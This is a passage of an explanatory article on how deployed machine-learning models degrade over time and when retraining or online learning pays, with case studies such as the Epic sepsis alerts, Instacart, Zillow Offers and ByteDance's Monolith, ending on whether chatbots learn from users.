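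Facebook's 2018 figures show a similar concentration in a real company. Only three of the seven services, Search, Sigma and News Feed, trained their models on a fixed schedule at least daily. Together they used about 83% of the listed computing capacity for predictions, and News Feed alone used 75%. Capacity is only a rough measure of the number of predictions, since a complicated model needs more computing for each one. The list also leaves out advertising.

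No published dataset covering many organisations records both the age of deployed models and the number of predictions each one makes. Xin and colleagues counted training runs and deployments but not predictions, and the surveys counted respondents. The share of predictions that come from recently updated models is therefore unknown, though it is probably much higher than the share of organisations that update their models often.

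## What happens to a model that is left unchanged, and when does retraining pay?

A frozen model's weights stay the same, so its accuracy falls only if the inputs or the correct answers change. A company that hasn't retrained a model for two years may have neglected it, or may have correctly judged that it still works.

### How quickly accuracy falls

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) found that model quality declined with age in 91% of 128 pairings of a model type with a dataset. The four model types were ridge regression (a form of linear regression), random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. The 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the share prices of 11 companies.

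For each pairing, the researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each simulation picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested that model on data from a random number of days later. They measured ageing as

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at the time of training

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, which can be mild or serious depending on how well the model fit at first. The models initially explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in the outcome. If the outcome's total variation stays the same, doubling the squared error lowers the share explained from 90% to 80% for the best model, but from 70% to 40% for the weakest.

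The 91% comes from models that no company had deployed, and flight delays and share prices account for 26 of the 32 datasets, so it doesn't estimate how many deployed models get worse. Vela and colleagues also don't say how large an increase in error counted as degradation, so the figure may include some very small increases. But they left out datasets with abrupt changes, which do the most damage.

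Models aged in different ways. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. In other pairings of model and dataset, the typical error barely changed but the spread widened, so an average would have hidden a growing number of bad predictions. Some models got worse and then improved again. The errors of a neural network trained on only three months of weather data rose and fell with the seasons, and peaked higher than those of one trained on a full year.

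Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift. This is too strong if drift means any change in P(x, y). A frozen model's average error depends only on its weights and P(x, y), so if the error rises, P(x, y) must have changed. Their results support a narrower claim, that visible shifts in the data are a poor guide to lost accuracy. The waiting-time data had outliers and a downward trend, yet one model's errors on it stayed flat for years. Other models failed suddenly on data that grew slowly and predictably.

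The losses from not retraining also varied widely between two experiments from 2025. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict failures in data centres. On records from the Chinese company Alibaba, a model they never retrained scored at least 4% lower within a month than most of the retrained ones on a measure of how well it ranked failing jobs above successful ones. The loss was much larger in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, where models predicting whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall averaged about 66% accuracy with no retraining and 83% with the best schedule the researchers could find in hindsight.

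### A hospital alert during COVID-19

Experiments like these isolate the effect of time. In real incidents other things change too, so it can be hard to tell whether the model got worse at all.

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health records company Epic, scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Three weeks before, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%.

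Part of this rise can be explained without a fault in the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to about 14%. The other 410 or so alerts a day had another cause, most obviously the new disease.

Nurses were the first to notice that there were too many alerts, and their reports led the University of Michigan to pause the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. This protected the nurses' time without retraining the model, which would have been hard to do quickly for a disease with almost no past cases.

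Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been mostly right. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But even a correct alert can be unhelpful if it prompts staff to follow steps designed for bacterial sepsis when the patient has a virus.

The model also had weaknesses that drift doesn't explain. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. It had apparently learned to recognise when doctors already suspected sepsis. Retraining on more recent records of the same kind would not fix this. Epic has since released a second version, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction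 Model* evaluated on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The new version still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied widely between institutions.

### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart, a US grocery delivery service, predicts whether each item will be on the shelf when a shopper reaches the store. In mid-March 2020, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitiser and staple foods. According to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), a metric Instacart used to check the model fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted the engineers.

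Instacart retrained the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and adjusted its settings. It also recalculated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, which updates the inputs but not the weights. By early June the metric was back to about 85%, a recovery of three-quarters of the loss in just under three months.

Retraining probably explains only part of the improvement, because the engineers changed several things at once and stores may have restocked. The metric is also ambiguous. Vanian describes it as a measure of how many items shoppers find, so empty shelves, rather than wrong predictions, may have caused some of the original fall.

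In its own later account, Instacart puts more weight on a different remedy, adjustable thresholds for showing an item as available. Engineers built these because the models needed many new observations before they adapted, and retraining was difficult during a crisis. Suppose the app normally lists anything with at least a 60% chance of being in stock. Raising the threshold to 80% hides the items between 60% and 80%, so customers see a smaller selection but receive more of what they order. Instacart could set different thresholds for different retailers, locations and product categories without retraining anything.

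### Zillow's disputed losses

Zillow, a US property website, used an algorithm and human analysts to price homes that it bought, renovated and resold. Zillow (2021) announced on November 2 that it would close this business, Zillow Offers. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive, and it predicted a further loss of $240 million to $265 million. Chief executive Rich Barton describes the error rate as "far more volatile than we thought possible" in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021).

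Concept drift may not fully explain this case, because investors who sued Zillow also blame its managers' decisions. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, they allege that the algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising, which caused Zillow to miss its buying targets in June 2021. The investors say managers then raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% in a programme called Project Ketchup, and purchases more than doubled in a quarter, according to court rulings that Zillow (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. They say Zillow also cut what it paid renovation contractors, many of whom then took on less work, which left a backlog of homes it couldn't sell.

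A rough calculation suggests that if managers had added the maximum manual increase to every home, they would have caused most of the loss even without any error in the algorithm. According to the lawsuit, there were nearly 18,000 overpriced homes and a write-down of up to $569 million, or about $32,000 per home. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The maximum increase of 7% would add $28,000 to a home of that price. However, the rulings do not give the average increase.

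Both accounts could be partly right. If the algorithm did underestimate prices early in 2021, that was an effect of drift, and the managers' increases were an attempt to correct it by hand. It is less clear that retraining would have saved the business. Zillow told investors that summer about a new version of its valuation model, but still closed Zillow Offers a few months later. A company that resells houses is also slow to find out whether its valuations were right, because it has to renovate and sell each home first.

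A trial might have settled how much of Zillow's loss came from the forecasts and how much from the managers. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the lawsuit (Bishop 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If a judge approves the settlement, no court will decide the question.

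### A simple rule for how often to retrain

When a model does get worse, how often it makes sense to retrain it depends on the cost of retraining and how fast the model decays. The calculation below illustrates this with hypothetical figures.

Let *c* be the full cost of one retraining, including staff time and tests. Suppose a freshly trained model causes no avoidable loss, and that the daily loss then grows by *d* dollars each day. After *t* days the model is losing *dt* dollars a day. If the team retrains every *T* days, the losses over one cycle add up to dT²/2, which averages dT/2 per day. Adding the cost of retraining gives

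cost per day = c/T + dT/2

The first term falls as *T* gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/T² + d/2 = 0, and therefore

T = √(2c/d)

At that interval the two terms are equal and total √(2cd) per day. With *c* at $2,000, the results are as follows.

| Growth in daily loss, d | Best interval | Cost per day at the best interval | Cost per day if retrained weekly |
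|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 200 days | $20 | $286 |
| $10 | 20 days | $200 | $321 |
| $1,000 | 2 days | $2,000 | $3,786 |

Because of the square root, a model that decays 100 times faster needs retraining only ten times as often. Likewise, if automation cut *c* from $2,000 to $20, the best interval in the middle row would fall from 20 days to two. Large platforms may retrain daily partly because they have made each run cheap, and partly because small losses on heavy traffic add up to a large *d*.

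Retraining at half or twice the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%. In the middle row, both a 10-day and a 40-day schedule cost $250 a day. Engineers who choose a schedule by feel may therefore lose little if they are within a factor of two of the best interval. Daily retraining in the same row would cost $2,005 a day, about ten times the minimum.

When correct answers arrive late, the business loses money that no retraining schedule can save. Suppose the answers take 30 days to arrive, so even a new model has learned only from data at least 30 days old. Under the same assumptions, each model starts out losing 30*d* per day. The best retraining interval doesn't change, but with *d* at $10 the business loses an extra $300 a day, more than the $200 a day it was already spending on retraining and losing as the model aged. Getting the answers sooner would then be worth more than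 retraining more often.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes steady decay. Vela and colleagues found models that performed well for a year and then failed abruptly, and a pandemic can degrade a model as much in a week as several years normally would. The formula also assumes that every retraining succeeds, which is far from certain when a model helps produce its own training data.

### Deciding when to start

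A team that can't predict the decay can instead wait for a sign of it.

| Trigger | What starts the run | Does the team need correct answers to decide? | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A date | No | Retrains when nothing has changed and waits when something has |
| Drift trigger | A shift in the inputs | No | Reacts to harmless shifts and misses changes in the correct answers |
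| Performance trigger | Measured accuracy below a limit | Yes | Reacts late when answers are slow to arrive |
| Forecast | A prediction that keeping the old model will cost more | Yes, for earlier models | Fails when the future does not resemble the past |

All four still need recent correct answers to train on, and for fraud these can take weeks to arrive. An early warning from a drift trigger is useful even so, because a bank can lower a threshold or add a rule while it waits.

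Getting correct answers can also take a lot of work. In the data-centre systems that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues studied, engineers may have to investigate the cause of a failure before they can label it. The researchers therefore tested drift triggers that use only the inputs. These triggers apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each input separately. For every possible value of the input, the test compares the share of records below that value in the old data and in the new data. It reports a shift if the largest gap between the two shares is too big to be chance.

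Such tests can raise false alarms when a team runs many of them or uses large samples. A team that tests 20 unrelated inputs every day, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, will get at least one false alarm on 64% of days. The test detects a gap of about six percentage points with 1,000 records in each sample, and about 0.2 points with a million. A shift of 0.2 points may be real but is unlikely to affect predictions much.

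Performance triggers also produce false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 90% and a team labels 100 cases a week, about 7% of the weekly checks will show 85% or less by chance alone. A team that retrains at 85% would do so three or four times a year even if the model's accuracy never fell. The team can reduce false alarms by labelling more cases, which costs money, or by waiting for several bad weeks in a row, which delays its response to a real decline.

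In experiments by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, a drift detector that compared all the inputs found no drift in the Alibaba data, so it performed no better than never retraining. Two other detectors triggered retraining so often on Google's data that they used more energy than daily retraining. The detector that missed the drift at Alibaba was the best choice for Google, so a team can't assume that a detector that worked for someone else will suit its own data.

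### Forecasting whether a new model is worth it

A drift trigger has no information about costs. It would give the same signal to a shop that can retrain for $5 and to a hospital that must spend months validating the result. *When to retrain a machine learning model* builds the cost into the decision. It divides time into periods and gives each retraining schedule a total cost:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

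Here α = c/(eN), where *c* is the cost of one retraining, *e* the cost of a wrong prediction and *N* the number of predictions per period. Suppose a company makes 10,000 predictions a week, each wrong prediction costs $2 and retraining costs $2,000. Then α is 0.1, and retraining once breaks even if it cuts the error rate by two percentage points for five weeks.

The method needs a record of how earlier models performed as they aged. For example, a model trained in January and tested on March data gives one entry. A simple regression then predicts error rates from the training date, the test date, the time between them and a summary of how far the data has shifted. It can do this even for models that nobody has trained yet, and it gives each prediction as a range.

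In each period, the software makes cautious estimates of the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. Each estimate is a level that the cost should stay below with 95% probability. The software recommends the option with the lower estimate, then adds the latest results to its records for the next period.

On the electricity data, the answer depends strongly on α. At α = 0.1, the best schedule in hindsight had between five and six retrainings over eight periods. At α = 0.9, it had none, although accuracy was then 66% instead of 83%. Those 17 points of accuracy over eight periods are worth 1.36 in the formula, while 5.6 retrainings would carry a penalty of 5.04. The forecasting method averaged 2.5 retrainings at the lower α and 0.1 at the higher. ADWIN, a common drift detector, signaled about one retraining in both cases because it does not use α.

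The forecasting method had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven datasets. On the flight delay dataset, it came a close second to an older method that also considers costs. On the electricity dataset with a low retraining cost, it still retrained less than half as often as the ideal schedule and reached 75% accuracy. It also relies on results from a series of earlier models to predict what comes next. A team with its first model doesn't have those results, and results from 2019 would not have helped Instacart in March 2020.

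### What retraining costs

For many predictive models, retraining costs more in staff time than in computing. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (Majidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ten-hour run on a large rented Amazon machine, which costs about $370. Two days of an engineer's time to prepare data and check the new model could easily cost more.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that training only on recent data used up to 25% less energy than training on the full history, with almost no effect on accuracy. Retraining only when a detector found drift, instead of every week, saved about 40% of the energy on the Alibaba data but only 7% to 10% on the other two datasets. The savings from drift detection are best cases, because the researchers picked the best detector for each dataset after seeing the results.

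The 40% saving is only about 1,000 kilojoules a year, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours, which a two-kilowatt heater uses in just over eight minutes. No company would change its retraining schedule to save that much electricity on one small model. A 40% saving would matter for a model that needs thousands of processors, but experiments on small models can't show whether the percentage would be the same.

Majidi and colleagues avoid some retraining by reusing old models. Many patterns return, such as weekend traffic or winter electricity demand, so their software stores each trained model and reuses it when it predicts similar data. On five datasets, this gave about the same accuracy as scheduled retraining at an eighth of the cost. Most of that saving seems to come from abandoning the schedule, since reusing models cost only 12% less than retraining only when the data had changed.

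### When to leave a model alone

The simplest reason not to retrain is that the decay has a limit. Suppose a neglected model's losses grow at first but never exceed $150 a day, perhaps because staff catch the worst mistakes. With *c* at $2,000 and *d* at $10, even the best retraining schedule costs $200 a day, so the company should keep the old model. Under the assumptions of the simple rule, retraining pays only if the losses would eventually exceed √(2cd) per day.

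*When to retrain a machine learning model* gives a similar check for a fixed number of periods, *T*. If *L* is the most that one extra period of newer data can change the error rate, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. If the result is below one, the team shouldn't retrain. With eight periods, α = 0.9 and a gain of at most one percentage point per period, the limit is 8 − 9.5 = −1.5, so the team can rule out retraining without forecasting anything.

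It is harder to decide whether to retrain after a temporary shock. A model retrained on ten days of panic buying may be wrong again when the buying stops, and the team then has to retrain it again. Changing a threshold or pausing an alert is faster than retraining and easier to undo. If the change lasts, the team will have collected better data by the time it retrains.

Operators sometimes have good reason to distrust retraining. Vela and colleagues list ways automatic retraining can go wrong, including forgetting old patterns and producing a different model merely because the random starting point changed. They report that many high-risk industries, such as healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for this reason. A hospital may therefore keep using a slightly outdated model whose errors the staff know while engineers spend several months testing its replacement.

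## Where does learning run continuously, and what does it gain?

Online learning is most common in recommendation and advertising, where new content makes models outdated fastest. A short-video app gets new videos every minute, and a model that finished training last night has learned nothing about them, whereas a hospital can wait several months for a new model. The best-documented example is Monolith, a system from the Chinese company ByteDance, which *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. ByteDance owns TikTok, but the product named in the paper is BytePlus Recommend, a service for other businesses, so the paper is not direct evidence of how often TikTok's own feed changes.

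### From a click to new weights

Monolith's models have two kinds of weights. Most are in embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user, video or other item. The rest, called dense weights, belong to a neural network that combines the embeddings and predicts, for example, whether a user will click on a video.

Engineers first train a model on stored data in the ordinary way. After it enters service, training continues on live data:

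1. The app logs what users do. If someone taps on a cooking video, the tap goes into one queue. The inputs behind the recommendation, such as the user's ID and the video's ID, go into another.
2. A program called a joiner matches the tap with the inputs, using a key that identifies the request. People may buy an item days after first seeing it, so the joiner moves inputs that have waited a long time from memory to disk.
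3. Training machines read the matched examples as they arrive and adjust the weights.
4. At regular intervals, the system copies changed weights to the serving machines, which answer users' requests and keep working during the copy. No person approves each copy.

Most recommendations get no click, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the non-clicks and corrects each prediction for the missing ones. Suppose 10,000 views produce 100 clicks, a rate of 1%. If the software keeps one non-click in ten, the training data has 100 clicks and 990 non-clicks, and the model learns a click rate of 9.2%. Adding ln(0.1), or about −2.3, to the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), brings the 9.2% back to 1%.

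The models take up several terabytes, so the system can't copy everything each minute. But only a small share of users and videos appear in any one minute, and the software sends only the embeddings that have changed since the last copy. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 100,000 embeddings change in a minute. Each has 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes, or about 4 KB:

100,000 × 4 KB ≈ 400 MB per minute

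The serving machines receive new dense weights only once a day, when traffic is lowest. Every training example affects these weights, so they already reflect an enormous number of clicks, and another minute of data barely changes them. A new video's embedding has few examples behind it, so a minute of clicks can change it a lot. The serving machines therefore combine embeddings about a minute old with dense weights that may be a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from this mismatch.

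The 400 MB figure may be far too low for the largest models. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a ByteDance production system in which more than 10% of embeddings changed within ten minutes. The video app Kuaishou has reported a model of 200 terabytes. Sending 10% of a model that size through a 100-gigabit connection takes over 26 minutes, so changes would pile up faster than the network could deliver them. The researchers propose training small corrections directly on the serving machines, using the last ten minutes of traffic. They tested this on a cluster of eight machines, not on live users.

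### How much the fresher models gained

Liu and colleagues measure the benefit with AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked example higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Their first test used seven days of public ad-click records from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days, then simulated online learning by splitting the last two days into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. The model predicted clicks in each piece before training on it. The comparison model was trained in one batch and was not updated after the first five days.

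| Time between updates | AUC with online learning | AUC with batch training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 points |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 points |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 points |

With updates every 30 minutes, the model correctly ordered about 37 more pairs out of every 10,000. Updates every five hours gave about two-thirds of that gain, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added only about 2 pairs per 10,000. The test didn't include the one-minute interval that ByteDance uses in production.

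The second test compared online and batch training for an advertising model on live traffic. Over seven days, *Monolith* reports daily AUC improvements of 14.0% to 18.1%. These percentages can't be compared directly with the Criteo figures, because a 16% increase from 79.4% would give an AUC of 92%. The paper doesn't give the live model's AUC or explain how the improvement was calculated. If the batch model's AUC was 65%, a 16% increase would raise it to 75.4%, or to only 67.4% if the increase applied just to the part above 50%, as in some advertising papers.

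The gain also depends on the age of the batch model used for comparison. In the Criteo test, that model was never more than two days old, but the paper doesn't give the age of the one used in the live test. The live system may also have handled many more new ads and users, for which a batch model has no trained embeddings. The live test is therefore good evidence that online learning helped this advertising model, but the Criteo test is a better guide to the gain from shorter update intervals.

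Yu, Chen and colleagues also used Criteo data and found a much larger effect. Over one hour, a model without updates had an AUC 2.24% lower than one updated every ten minutes. The loss was 0.19% on another public dataset and 1.29% on ByteDance's own data. They started from a checkpoint from the first day, while Liu and colleagues started with five days of training. A model trained on less data improves more with each new example, so part of the gain may come from more data rather than fresher data.

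### Streaming recommenders before and after Monolith

Engineers had studied stale models for years before Monolith. A 2014 paper on predicting ad clicks at Facebook became a standard reference for the problem, and Weibo's engineers later cited it for the claim that a model's performance slowly falls if nobody updates it. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) found gains from retraining in search advertising but warned about unusual days. People search for different things on Labor Day, so a model that trains on the holiday's data may learn patterns that don't apply on other days, and corrupted data makes the problem worse.

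*WeiPS* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Weibo, a Chinese social network, that sends new weights to the serving machines within seconds. The whole process still takes minutes because the system has to wait for each user's reaction before learning from it. If the wait is too short, the system records late clicks as non-clicks, but a longer wait delays every update. Within a ten-second period, at least 90% of updates went to weights that had already changed in that period, so combining updates for a few seconds before sending them avoids most of the network traffic.

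Updating every few seconds leaves no time to test each version before release. WeiPS instead has the model predict the outcome of each new example before training on it, which gives a running measure of accuracy. If the measure crosses a threshold, the system can automatically roll back to an earlier checkpoint. It can average several measurements to reduce false alarms, and engineers can choose a version by hand. But users receive the bad version before a rollback happens, and the measure covers only items the model selected for display, so feedback loops are possible.

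Monolith saves checkpoints only once a day, which Liu and colleagues justify by estimating how much learning is lost when machines fail. If the weights are spread over 1,000 machines and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one machine fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users, each failure loses one day of learning about 15,000 of them. This is a good argument for machine failures, but it doesn't cover bad updates. If faulty data damaged the weights on all 1,000 machines, restoring the last checkpoint could lose up to a day of learning about every user.

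*Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) mainly describes incremental training once a day, despite its title. In live tests, weekly retraining raised the rate at which recommendations led to purchases by 2.5% over a model with no retraining, and daily retraining raised it by 20.3%. The gap between weekly and daily is surprisingly large, because a model retrained weekly is only three or four days old on average and should keep a good part of the benefit if accuracy fell steadily. The paper doesn't give the length of the tests or margins of error, so chance may explain some of the difference.

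The report also helps clarify what Grubhub's 45-fold cost saving is measured against, since Huyen gives two different comparisons. Retraining from scratch took three hours on 30 days of data, on a machine that cost $12 an hour. Egg gives the cost as $1,080 a month, which matches one run a day, so the comparison is probably with daily retraining from scratch. Training on one new day of data instead of 30 days would explain a 30-fold saving, but Egg doesn't explain the rest.

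Some large companies still update their models continuously. Instagram's early ranking stage has the fastest updates of the recent examples, at 15 seconds, and the advertising model in *TWICE* gets new weights every hour. Yu, Chen and colleagues call streaming only the changed weights "industry-standard practice". That reasonably describes how companies move very large models, but it doesn't establish how many companies stream updates this way.

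### Bandits and learning on phones

Some online learning needs only a few numbers. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, such as headlines, sometimes picking the one with the best record and sometimes one that has had little testing. Suppose headline A got 8 clicks in 100 views and headline B got 1 click in 10. B's click rate is slightly higher, but ten views are too few to be sure that B is better.

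A method called Thompson sampling uses this uncertainty. For each headline it draws a random click rate from those that fit the record so far, then shows the headline with the higher draw. If all click rates were equally plausible at the start, the software draws from Beta(9, 93) for A and Beta(2, 10) for B, and shows B about 75% of the time. After each view it updates one of the counts. If readers keep ignoring B, its draws fall and it appears less often.

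*Freshness-Aware Thompson Sampling* (2014) applied the method to document recommendations. The software adjusted how strongly it favoured new documents based on how risky a bad suggestion would be in the user's situation. Over 28 days, this worked better than fixed settings.

Bandit algorithms are useful when the right answer changes within hours. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) gives the example of a search for "giant squid in California", which appeared on February 1, 2010, after a local news story, and disappeared from the test data two days later. Four results had similar click rates at first, but a video eventually got the most clicks. Nightly retraining would have come too late for many of these searches. According to the paper, many searches of this kind attract few users, so even a fast algorithm may have too little data.

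A phone keyboard that adds an unusual surname to a personal dictionary on the device changes its stored words but not its model's weights. Google's Gboard has also used federated learning, in which phones train a model on their owners' typing and send the resulting weight changes, not the text, to a server. The server combines changes from many phones into a shared model. Google still has to send that model out to phones, so the weights on a phone don't necessarily reflect what its owner typed that day.

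*Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) describes software designed to save computing on small devices. It trains only when a drift detector raises an alarm, and takes more training steps when the drift is larger.

### Factories

Factories have plenty of drift because lamps, suppliers and cutting tools change. MVTec (2025), a German machine-vision software company, added a feature called Continual Learning to its HALCON product in November 2025. If a supplier's parts change colour, factory staff can retrain an inspection model with five to ten images on an ordinary processor. This is quick retraining rather than online learning, because a person collects the images and starts the run. MVTec promises that the model will still recognise what it learned before, but its announcement gives no test results.

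Bosch has tested a related method on its own records from a high-volume precision-machining process and on streaming data from its machines. The resulting paper, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), reports large improvements, but these research results are not evidence that Bosch's factories run models that update themselves.

Measuring a chip's quality can be expensive or slow, so chip factories have few measurements and use software to predict the results from sensor readings. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a system that combines a stable general model with a small part that adapts to incoming data. The small part can learn only when someone takes a measurement. The paper tests the system on two real semiconductor datasets that drifted over time.

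Continuous updates don't always help. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) tested 19 methods that stay fixed after training and 10 that can keep updating. It cites a companion benchmark in which the fixed methods did better overall, even though the updating methods could learn new patterns and discard old ones. One possible reason is that a detector that keeps learning can come to treat a slowly developing fault as normal. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection, similarly warns that errors can accumulate, and recommends human checks and regular audits on recent production data.

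### Catastrophic forgetting

Learning from new data can also make a model lose what it learned earlier. Take the small fraud detector again, with z = −6 + 1.5a + 0.8n. An order to a new address (*a* = 1) on a card with six recent payments gets a score of 0.57. In December, thousands of honest customers send presents to new addresses, and the data contain too few frauds to keep the weight on *a* at 1.5. Suppose online learning reduces that weight to zero, without any engineer deciding that new addresses are safe, and for simplicity leaves the others alone. In January, a thief's order with the same inputs would score only 0.23.

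Neural networks also forget old abilities as they learn new ones. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) explain in an earlier version of *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* that this happens because what a network has learned is spread over many shared weights. Limiting how far the weights can move protects old abilities but slows the learning of new ones. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off.

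A model that keeps learning can quickly forget what it learned earlier. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) trained models on a sequence of question-answering tasks and measured a memory half-life, the number of later tasks after which accuracy on earlier material falls below half its starting value. With ordinary training on each new task, the half-life was one task on two datasets and two tasks on the third. The best single remedy extended it to between 4 and 11 tasks, and the best combinations to between 19 and 44, but accuracy on old material still fell over time.

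The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples with the new ones. Some factories can't do this because they have too much data to store or aren't allowed to keep it. The method tested at Bosch reconstructs approximate old examples from the model itself. It relies on a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, a trained network's weights are close to a weighted sum of its gradients on the training examples:

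θ ≈ Σ λᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, Φ for the network's output, xᵢ for an example and λᵢ for how much that example counts. The software starts with random inputs and adjusts them until the sum comes close to the actual weights. It then trains on these reconstructions along with the new data. The technique comes from attacks that extract private training data, so a company that isn't allowed to keep old records should check whether it is allowed to reconstruct them.

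Forgetting probably does less harm in a system like Monolith. Training on one user's clicks doesn't directly change another user's embedding, and the shared dense weights move slowly. Some forgetting is deliberate, since Monolith deletes embeddings for users and videos that have been inactive for a set time. A feed usually works fine after forgetting last year's dance trend, but a fraud detector still needs to recognize last year's scam because thieves may try it again.

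### Why online learning is rare elsewhere

Feeds and advertising suit online learning because feedback on predictions is fast and plentiful, tastes change quickly, and a single mistake does little harm. Few other uses of machine learning meet all of these conditions.

| Setting | When the correct answer arrives | How much data arrives | Cost of one mistake | How fast patterns change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
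| Video feed | Seconds to minutes | Millions of views a day | A dull video | Minutes to days |
| Card fraud | Often weeks | About one fraud per 1,000 payments | A stolen payment or an angry customer | Days to months |
| Chip quality | When someone measures the chip | Few measured chips | Wasted material | Gradually, or at once after a change of equipment |
| Hospital risk score | Hours or days, and sometimes unclear | At most hundreds of patients a day per hospital | Harm to a patient | Usually slowly, but suddenly in a pandemic |

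Large amounts of data also make it easier to catch a bad update. Suppose an update lowers a click or purchase rate from 1% to 0.9%. Engineers need about 90,000 cases to distinguish that drop from chance at three standard errors. A feed with a million views a minute collects them in about five seconds, so engineers can roll back the update almost immediately. A shop with 2,000 orders a day would need 45 days, and by then online learning would have changed the weights many more times.

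Continuous learning is hard when the correct answers arrive late. *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain* (Hao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts late deliveries and adapts using training signals it generates itself. Adapting this way improved its predictions considerably after moves between four different supply-chain settings. The model can learn without waiting for the delivery, but training on its own signals can also reinforce its errors. Language models also rarely find out quickly and clearly whether their output was right, though the code editor Cursor trains on live feedback to its suggestions.

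Research hasn't removed these obstacles. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports that continual training and its challenges were the main subject when 23 researchers met in October 2025. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls routine weight updates "a trust problem" as well as a technical one. Before allowing them, a company needs ways to block poisoned data, test for lost abilities and explain later why the model changed. A team that already retrains every night may find these safeguards too much work for a slightly more up-to-date model.

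It is therefore unsurprising that only 3% to 4% of survey respondents reported continuous learning. Even platforms with fast feedback often update only once a day. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes tests on a large recommendation platform, where 1% of traffic alone accounts for millions of items shown a day. The platform updates its ranking model daily, and the researchers designed their addition to follow the same schedule.

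Fresh inputs, such as the user descriptions in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, can also provide some of the benefit of fresh weights. The system's engineers decided against recalculating these descriptions after every action because of the computation required. The weights still matter, since a six-month-old version of the model lost 3.40 points of its measured gain, but ordinary retraining can prevent a loss that occurs over months.

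## Do deployed language models learn from the people who use them?

Almost all language models keep the same weights while people use them. If a user corrects a chatbot's date for a treaty, the chatbot may give the right date for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is now part of its input, but it can make the same mistake in a new conversation. Praise has no effect on the weights either, as Transformer points out. The company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation and train a later version on it. The maker of the code editor Cursor has shortened the wait for such a version from months to hours.

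### Which conversations companies may train on

In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as improving by "further training on the conversations people have with it". This training produces a later version of the model, though readers could easily think that the model they are talking to is learning from them.

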